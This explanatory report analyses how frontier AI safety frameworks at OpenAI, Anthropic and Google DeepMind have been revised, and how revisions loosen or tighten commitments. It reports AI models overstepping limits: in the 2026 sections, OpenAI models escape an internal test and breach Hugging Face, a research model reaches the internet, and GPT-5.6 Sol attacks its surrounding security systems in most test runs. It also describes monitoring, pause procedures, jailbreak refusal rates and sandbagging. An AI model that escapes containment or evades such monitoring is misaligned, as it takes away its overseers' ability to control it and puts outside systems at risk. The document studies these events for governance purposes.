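# How voluntary AI safety frameworks change over time, and why

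## What a voluntary safety framework is and how a revision can change it

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. It covers frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Severe risks are those of very large-scale harm, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

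The frameworks are voluntary in that each company wrote its own and can rewrite it. California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but the law leaves much of the content to the developer. Anyone who wants to know what a company has promised therefore needs to check which version is in force and what the last revision changed.

### What a framework contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of voluntary AI safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and lists nine elements that most of them share.

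A framework normally starts with risk categories, the kinds of danger the company tracks. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Some companies also track mass persuasion, models that copy themselves onto other computers, or models that deceive their developers. The lists vary considerably. When METR did its survey, Meta tracked only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while the chipmaker NVIDIA included unlawful discrimination on its list.

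Each category then needs a threshold, the level of capability at which the company must respond. OpenAI's 2025 version sets two. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wants to create a known threat. It is Critical if it could let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity.

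Some safeguards limit use through filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and access restricted to vetted customers. Others protect the model's files against theft, because a thief who has the files can run the model without the filters. All twelve companies promise limits on use, and eleven promise to protect the files. Fewer commit to what they will do if the safeguards are not ready in time. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development, which is the pause commitment most often argued about in these documents. Only seven promise to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. If a company tests carelessly, it will find its model below the threshold, and none of the other promises will apply.

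Company insiders make most of the decisions. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold the company to its public mission. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it. The first version of OpenAI's framework (2023) set up a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff to advise the company's leadership and board.

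Amendments follow much the same process. At Anthropic, the same two officers propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log, but it does not have to give advance notice. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky also acknowledged that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was.

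### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024.

Four days later the British and South Korean governments, hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies had signed. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also agreed to set its own thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risk below them. Companies may change their approach, but they must explain the changes and their reasons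 publicly. The text specifies no penalty for breaking these commitments.

Four more companies signed later. The first edition of METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), had only three detailed frameworks to compare. By December 2025 there were twelve. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

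*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks and calculated that a company could reach 54 percent, three times the median score, by adopting the best practice found in any of them on every point.

### Why companies make these promises and why they drop them

Reputation is the most obvious motive. Customers, investors and prospective employees cannot watch a company test its models, so a published promise is some of the little evidence they have. The threat of regulation is another motive. A government may impose rules if an industry does not restrain itself, and a credible code can make those rules seem unnecessary, or at least lead to milder ones. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the advocacy organisation Future of Life Institute, observed that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance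 deadlines approached. That fits the regulatory motive, though by then the companies faced actual law, which is a stronger incentive than the prospect of it.

Companies may also want a shared standard. A careful developer is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors follow the same rules, and whoever writes the first draft has a good chance of shaping later versions. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as an example that others might draw on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, says company frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

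But safety measures cost companies money. Tests take time, filters turn away some legitimate customers, and a model earns nothing while its release is delayed. In 2026, OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

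Companies find it easier to follow a safety code when their competitors follow it too, but a voluntary code cannot guarantee that they will. Some companies may free-ride, which means benefiting from the code's reputation without doing what it requires. A company that signs and then does little still appears on the list of signatories. If enough companies do this, signing no longer improves any company's reputation, even for those that kept their commitments.

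A rival that skips the safeguards, even one that never signed, may ship sooner and take the market. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it rewrote its policy in 2026. It said that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It added that this had not yet happened. The argument is coherent, but any company in a race can make it about its competitors, so it needs evidence of what those competitors are doing.

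Each explanation predicts that companies would loosen their promises at a different time. If companies keep their promises because of the threat of regulation, they would loosen them when political support for regulation weakens. If the main reason is expense, they would loosen them as a model nears a threshold that requires them to pay for new safeguards. If they are responding to rivals, they would loosen them after a competitor acts.

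### Seven ways to loosen one clause

A framework might say, "We will not release a model at level High until safeguard S is in place." In this invented example, the company tracks models' abilities in biology and cyberattack. A model is High in biology once it can guide a novice in making a known biological weapon, and S is a filter on dangerous requests plus protection of the model's files against foreign intelligence services.

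| Loosening | What the company changes | What it can now do | Tightening counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a category | It stops tracking cyberattack | Release a model that is expert at hacking, without S | Adding a category |
| Raising a threshold | High now begins where a model helps an expert to invent a new weapon | Release, without S, a model that can guide a novice to a known one | Lowering the threshold |
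| Weakening a safeguard | S now means the filter alone | Release a High model whose files a foreign state could steal | Adding to S, or setting it a harder test |
| Narrowing scope | "Release" now means sale to the general public | Supply a High model to selected businesses without S | Counting use by the company's own staff as release |
| Adding a competitor clause | "…unless a rival has released a comparable model without S" | Drop S as soon as one rival does | Promising S whatever rivals do |
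| Postponing a duty | S must be in place within six months after release | Sell a High model for six months without S | Requiring S before training ends |
| Making wording vaguer | "We will take appropriate steps towards S before release" | Release with S half built and call the steps appropriate | Naming a test that S must pass |

Removing a category, raising a threshold, weakening S and narrowing scope can all leave the wording of the clause unchanged, because the change is in a list or definition elsewhere in the document. A reader who checks only whether the promise is still there will miss them. Category removal tends to get noticed anyway. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported it in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. A month later, Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow the range of thieves that one of its security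 standards must stop.

The competitor clause is hard to classify because it can tighten or loosen a framework, depending on what the framework said before. A promise to pause if rivals do is a tightening for a company that had no pause commitment, but a loosening for one that had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

Many revisions also make several changes at once. In July 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete text of its risk reports, and in the same revision committed to disclosing when it redacts part of the public version. The first change loosened the framework and the second tightened it. Judging their combined effect requires weighing what each lets the company do, rather than counting the changes in each direction.

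### Vaguer wording, and honest corrections

A revision can make a text shorter or vaguer and also stricter. Suppose the company defines the filter in S as a program that blocks any request containing one of 500 listed words. Attackers soon learn to use other words, which makes the filter useless, but the company can keep it running, release its model and still comply. If the company replaces the list with "protection good enough that a novice cannot get meaningful help", the clause becomes shorter and less precise, but much harder to satisfy honestly.

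Under most frameworks, however, the company itself judges what is good enough. Anthropic now prefers to require strong arguments for safety over fixed lists of controls, which it came to see as too rigid, and it concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that commitments this vague make it hard for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept them. Vaguer wording can therefore require more of a company and still make its failures less likely to be caught.

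A revision can make a framework clearer or longer without making it a stronger commitment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one but concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The Future of Life Institute judged the fuller frameworks of 2026 to have "weak teeth".

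A correction is a change that new evidence justifies, but its wording can be the same as a retreat's. Suppose careful trials show that novices who use a High model get no further towards a weapon than novices with a search engine, and the company then raises the threshold. It may now release the model without S, as in the table, but the model is less dangerous than the company had feared, and keeping the old threshold would waste effort needed for other risks. The company could make the same edit as a retreat, for example if it had run no trials, the model was finished, S was months late and launch was less than a week away.

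Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the text. It helps to know whether the evidence for a change existed before the company needed the change, whether outsiders can examine it, and whether it bears on the clause that changed. The company's record of revisions also matters, because honest corrections should sometimes make its duties stricter. Even with this information, the answer may be unclear. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. It disclosed that it had recently missed the three-month deadline by three days. The reason is plausible and the breach was trivial, but outsiders had only the company's word that the tests would improve.

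### Versions at three companies

The dates below come from the companies' documents, except for OpenAI's last entry, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Version numbers are a rough guide to the size of a change. Anthropic's version 2.2 was the footnote revision, and its version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The table leaves out the Frontier Governance Framework, a companion document that OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to show how its practices meet new legal requirements.

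| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Beta (18 December) | 1.0 (19 September) | none |
| 2024 | none | 2.0 (15 October) | 1.0 (17 May) |
| 2025 | 2 (15 April) | 2.1 (31 March), 2.2 (14 May) | 2.0 (4 February), 3.0 (22 September) |
| 2026 | Rewrite announced (18 August) | 3.0 (24 February), 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May), 3.4 (8 July) | 3.1 (17 April) |

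## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has published two full versions of its framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company labels version 2, replaced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in April 2025. Sixteen months later, OpenAI found that it might have built a model at the framework's highest level of danger, so the wording it had chosen in 2025 had practical consequences.

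### The beta and version 2 compared

| Clause | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Release | Only if the risk with safeguards in place scores medium or below | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
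| Further development | Only if the risk with safeguards in place scores high or below | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before each covered release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties will audit the test results | Third parties test if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available |
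| Emergency drills | At least once a year, as a recommended minimum | A lower priority than continuous testing |
| Weaker safeguards at a rival | No clause | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on conditions |

Under the beta, OpenAI would test a model in each category with and without safeguards, and give each result one of the four levels. It could release the model only if the scores with safeguards were medium or lower. OpenAI (2025) restated the corresponding limit on development in an update for the Paris AI summit that February, two months before replacing the beta.

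Version 2 abandoned the second round of scoring, which OpenAI called a flawed way to judge safeguards. The criticism was fair, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will score low on a test of dangerous knowledge, even though a user who gets around the refusals can still obtain that knowledge. OpenAI now lists the ways a harm could happen, chooses safeguards against each, decides how well each safeguard must work, and puts the results in a Safeguards Report. The company's Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. This process is more thorough, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk than to check a published score.

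OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, saying they played no operational part in its work. That is a strange thing to say about medium, which had been the highest level at which a model could be released. Still, a model below High needs no special safeguards under version 2, just as a medium model needed none before. The main loss is early warning, because OpenAI no longer has to announce that a category has moved from low to medium, though it still promises to publish its test results for major releases.

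Version 2 also raised some thresholds. The beta rated a model Critical if it could help anyone, even someone with no training, make a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Version 2 has no such clause for Critical, so the same ability in biology or chemistry now counts as High. The beta also rated a model High if it helped an expert develop a new threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw weak new threats as a sign that catastrophic ones might follow. Version 2 dropped that clause too. OpenAI's list of revisions includes neither change.

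In cybersecurity, OpenAI tightened the framework by lowering the threshold for its top risk level, Critical. Under the beta, a model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any model could do. Under version 2, it has to be able to do so in many well-protected, critical systems. Under both versions, a model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. The lower threshold made a Critical finding considerably easier to reach in 2026, when OpenAI's published evidence concerned a browser and an operating system rather than all software.

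### Research categories

Version 2 added a second list, for abilities that OpenAI studies but does not set thresholds for. It covers nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy (carrying out a long attack with no human direction), autonomous replication (surviving and copying itself without help), sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to work out how each could cause harm, develop better tests, and publish summaries where feasible.

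Most of the old autonomy category ended up here. Under the beta, a model was rated critical if it could copy its own files past OpenAI's security, or survive and replicate in the outside world with little instruction. Version 2 assigns no risk level to either ability. If autonomous replication becomes a serious concern, the listed response is to make it a tracked category, so OpenAI would have to amend the framework before the framework's usual duties applied.

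OpenAI gave a more specific reason for moving nuclear weapons within its framework. The essential knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get, so the company said it could not fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It still expected nuclear risks to be more severe than radiological ones and planned to prioritize them in its research.

The research list does impose some duties. If a model is High in a tracked category, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against misalignment, in which the model acts against its developers' intentions. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI must find a way to draw out its real ability or assume a cautious upper estimate.

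### How persuasion dropped out

The beta rated models' persuasiveness by comparing it with human efforts. A model rated medium could write as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece. One rated high could match a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

OpenAI had described what would happen if a newly trained model scored high. The Safety Advisory Group would accept the finding, and the company would delay the release and protect the model's files from thieves, probably including foreign disinformation groups. It could release the model only after safeguards lowered the score to medium. An outside audit would also have to confirm the result if OpenAI could find qualified auditors. Version 2 requires none of these steps for the same test result.

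To be tracked now, a risk has to meet five criteria. OpenAI stated that persuasion did not fit them and referred to its definition of severe harm, but it did not publish a judgement on each one. Applied in order, they come out roughly like this:

1. A risk is plausible if there is an identifiable path from the ability to a severe harm. Persuasion probably passes. A model that could sway a whole electorate might help a violent government into power, though the path runs through a great many people's decisions.
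2. It is measurable if tests can closely track the potential for that harm. This is doubtful. The beta proposed testing whether a model's articles changed political beliefs and whether its phishing emails fooled employees, but an effect on individuals is weak evidence about an effect on a country.
3. It is severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A manipulated election does neither by itself. Persuasion most likely fails here, and this is the criterion that OpenAI's explanation points to.
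4. It is net new if nobody could have brought about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost or with the same kind of attacker. Propaganda is old, but OpenAI had argued in the beta that models could make persuasive content almost free. On that argument persuasion passes.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable if the harm comes at once or no feasible measure can put it right. Opinions usually change slowly, and opponents can reply, so persuasion mostly fails, though a manipulated election may be very hard to reverse.

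A category must meet all five criteria, so failing on severity is enough to exclude it. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm had barely changed. The beta was already about risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or seriously harm or kill many people, and OpenAI tracked persuasion under that definition.

OpenAI chose the beta's categories as tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, so an ability belonged on the list if a catastrophe would involve it. Under version 2, an ability has to create the severe harm more directly. OpenAI did not apply this requirement strictly to AI self-improvement, which it kept because faster AI research could have severe but hard-to-predict consequences. If an indirect path to harm is enough for self-improvement, it isn't obvious why it should not be enough for persuasion.

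The criteria also can't explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework instead of putting it on the research list. That list covers abilities that do not meet all five criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm", and OpenAI put nuclear weapons on it.

OpenAI's reason was that other tools suit persuasion better. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned it to the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. In version 2, OpenAI added that many of the problems need society-wide responses, and cited its work with C2PA, which sets standards for recording where media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject.

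This argument has some merit. Instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, while a persuasive essay may be used for propaganda or for a public health campaign, and testing the model alone can't show which. A rule about who may use the model, and for what, is better suited to separating the two uses.

Critics thought OpenAI had given up too much. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy scholar, objected that the danger depends on who is exposed to it, and that children and people living under authoritarian governments may have much more to lose. Usage rules apply once customers have the model, and they work only if OpenAI catches those who break them, whereas the beta framework would have held the model back.

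OpenAI had already rated several recent models medium for persuasion, including o1 and GPT-4.5, so the category was one level away from blocking a release when OpenAI removed it. But the medium level was wide, running from the persuasiveness of an ordinary opinion piece to that of someone who can change a country, and OpenAI published nothing to suggest that a model was near the top of it. The ratings show that the rule might have come to restrict releases, but not that OpenAI removed it for that reason. OpenAI has since covered manipulation again, in the separate document it wrote in May 2026 to meet legal requirements.

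### The competitor clause

Version 2 also gave OpenAI a way to lower its safeguards that the beta had lacked. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that category. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. Then it must:

- judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
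- acknowledge publicly that it is making the change;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause is much narrower than a promise to match competitors, because OpenAI must keep some safeguards however careless a rival is. But its conditions are easiest to meet when the rival has behaved worst. If a dangerous model is already available without safeguards, OpenAI can argue that weakening its own adds little risk, and it can easily remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether each condition is met.

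Rivals can affect a decision even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to announce that this risk was the deciding factor. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its statements about Astra in August and September 2026.

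### What version 2 tightened

The largest improvement was in the rules for models that only OpenAI's own staff use. The beta defined deployment as release for external impact, so its release rule did not cover these models, although its limit on developing critical models did. Version 2 covers significant AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks, such as running code) inside the company if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity.

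OpenAI reasoned that a model good at hacking might get past its isolation and monitoring, which OpenAI relies on to detect every other risk. It wrote this more than a year before its own models did something similar. However, the clause covered large-scale internal use, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that it had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools.

Version 2 is also more specific about security. It lists the practices that a High model requires, including strict limits on access, round-the-clock incident response and regular outside security audits, whereas the beta largely left the details to OpenAI's security team. Employees gained the right to request summaries of test results, subject to limits for sensitive information. OpenAI also committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

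Version 2 is stronger than the beta on how to build safeguards, but it has looser rules on audits, drills and when OpenAI must test its models. OpenAI also dropped a monthly risk report that the beta had required from its Preparedness team, which ran the dangerous-capability tests.

### Astra and the pauses of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. That summer, models escaped from an internal OpenAI test and breached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing some research and stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training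 in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

The people responsible for the framework were also changing jobs. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), Constantin relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. The reorganisation did not violate version 2 of the framework, which doesn't assign the team any duties by name.

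On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates this conclusion to the night before. The company tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were ready, as its framework required.

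Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week training pause and said that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure computers. OpenAI described considerable cost and delay to its research. It also set out a new alarm procedure. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

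In the same announcement, OpenAI made its clearest admission that version 2 was no longer adequate. It wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and that it would revise the framework to cover training and release together. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the urgency came from the pace of progress at OpenAI and elsewhere. Axios reported that the company described the measures as more than a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

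OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. The evidence of capability was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer, and Astra found and used two more that nobody had known about. In a separate exercise led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

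The evidence about safeguards was good but less conclusive. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch requests that Astra failed to refuse, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol attacked the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, while the release was waiting on the results. The company later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

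Another pause followed almost at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The controls OpenAI had introduced over the summer had evidently not been enough.

During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that AI developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. It said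 it was working on a framework to formalize the practices.

The account of 18 November came closest to describing the new system. It covers research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet anyway, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

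These measures are demanding, but OpenAI presented them as an account of its practice. No version 3 appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page, and the November account was not labelled version 3. Version 2 therefore still seems to be in force, more than three months after OpenAI announced a rewrite. Until OpenAI publishes a new text, it could drop the stricter measures without amending its framework.

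### What OpenAI had to decide at Critical

Under Version 2, if a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But the detailed appendices describe only the standard for High. OpenAI left the Critical standard for later, writing that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had made that update.

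OpenAI had to decide when the halt began. Version 2 requires a halt once a model reaches the Critical threshold, but it already requires extra safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach it. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the cautious reading. It began restricting work on 7 August, more than three weeks before it made the designation.

OpenAI read the word "halt" less strictly than its literal meaning. It set new security requirements, paused the work on Astra that fell short and let the rest continue. On a literal reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI's best defence is that the new requirements were the standard, so each job could resume once it complied. The text allows that reading, because it only requires OpenAI to have "specified" a standard, not to publish it in advance or get anyone outside the company to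 agree to it.

OpenAI decided that the standard had to cover two routes to harm: criminals or hostile states using Astra to attack, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Covering both is sensible, and version 2 of the framework already distinguished them. But the framework doesn't specify how high Astra's refusal rate must be for a Critical model, or how much the filters behind it must catch.

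OpenAI also had to decide whether it could release a Critical model. The instruction for Critical mentions only halting development, but the general rules imply that release is possible once the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI read them that way. Under the beta, it would have had to show that safeguards lowered Astra's score two levels, from critical to medium. Astra might have passed that test, but OpenAI had dropped it for reasonable technical reasons and replaced it with a judgement by its own leadership, based on a standard written after the model existed.

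## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI wrote its standard for Critical models only after it had built such a model. A promise in Anthropic's early policy should have prevented this at Anthropic. The company said that by the time it developed models that needed one level of safeguards, it would have worked out how to test for the next level. It also promised to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. Anthropic withdrew the first promise in March 2025 and the second in February 2026.

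### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

Version 1.0, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and it required stronger filters and better protection of the model's files. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, later explaining that it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

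The policy set unusually exact requirements for testing. Anthropic had to devote 1 percent of computing power to drawing out a model's abilities, and its tests had to leave enough margin that a model trained with six times as much effective computing power would still fall below the threshold.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced both numbers with general requirements, such as matching the effort a real attacker would make. With it, Anthropic published a review of the policy's first year that admitted four lapses. One was the late round of testing described earlier. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It had also changed its autonomy tests without amending the policy, although the policy arguably required an amendment. In three of the four cases,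 version 2.0 relaxed or reworded the rule Anthropic had not met. The company judged the lapses harmless, and it was probably right that nobody could measure a sixfold margin with confidence. But a company that deletes a rule it has not met will look compliant the following year even if its testing has not improved.

The same revision set a stricter standard of proof. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance, but now it had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research and promised to seek outside experts' input on its assessments.

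Under version 1.0, the ability to replicate autonomously automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 made it a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because Anthropic no longer thought the abilities it first had in mind were dangerous enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI removed autonomous replication from its own list of tracked dangers six months later.

### Two revisions before Claude Opus 4

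Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model to which Anthropic applied ASL-3. The company revised its policy twice in the eight weeks before that release.

On 31 March, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into a lower one, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

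But version 2.1 also withdrew the promise to have the next level's tests ready. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, so the rule added needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The point about levels is reasonable, but reconsidering a list takes much less work than having tests ready, and Anthropic would have had to keep the old promise when it released Opus 4.

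Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before the release. It changed the footnote listing the thieves that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which made the standard easier to meet.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. The biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. They were more likely to bypass those safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters on almost any request, than to steal the model. Few employees could steal the model's files. The danger from automated AI research was that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

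The second argument is sound, but the first has a gap. An insider who stole the files and posted them online would give everyone permanent access to an unguarded model, whereas Anthropic can fix a jailbreak. Few insiders could do this, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Anthropic disclosed the change the same day, which counts in its favour. However, its explanation did not rely on any evidence that was new that week, and the company made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

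### What version 3.0 replaced

Until February 2026, the policy centred on what Anthropic's change log called "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic stated that it could not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

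| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Strongly argue that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model significantly helps expert teams to make far worse weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument about well-funded expert teams, including ones that might steal the model |
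| A model has enough access and ability to commit sabotage that raises the odds of catastrophe | Report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Strongly argue that models will not do this |
| A model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Research better security, log all critical development work, test alignment, improve its attacks on its own filters, and publish reviewed risk reports | Strongly argue that state-backed users, thieves, malicious insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

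Anthropic's plan for known weapons is close to the industry recommendation, and the company expects to meet both. The two differ much more on automated research, where the recommendation requires protection even against a company's own chief executive. Anthropic's plan there consists mainly of projects that would make such protection more achievable, and the company says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

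Version 3.0 also shortened the list of dangers. The old weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the new ones cover only chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 also removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, although Anthropic noted that it might be sensible to add earlier warning points.

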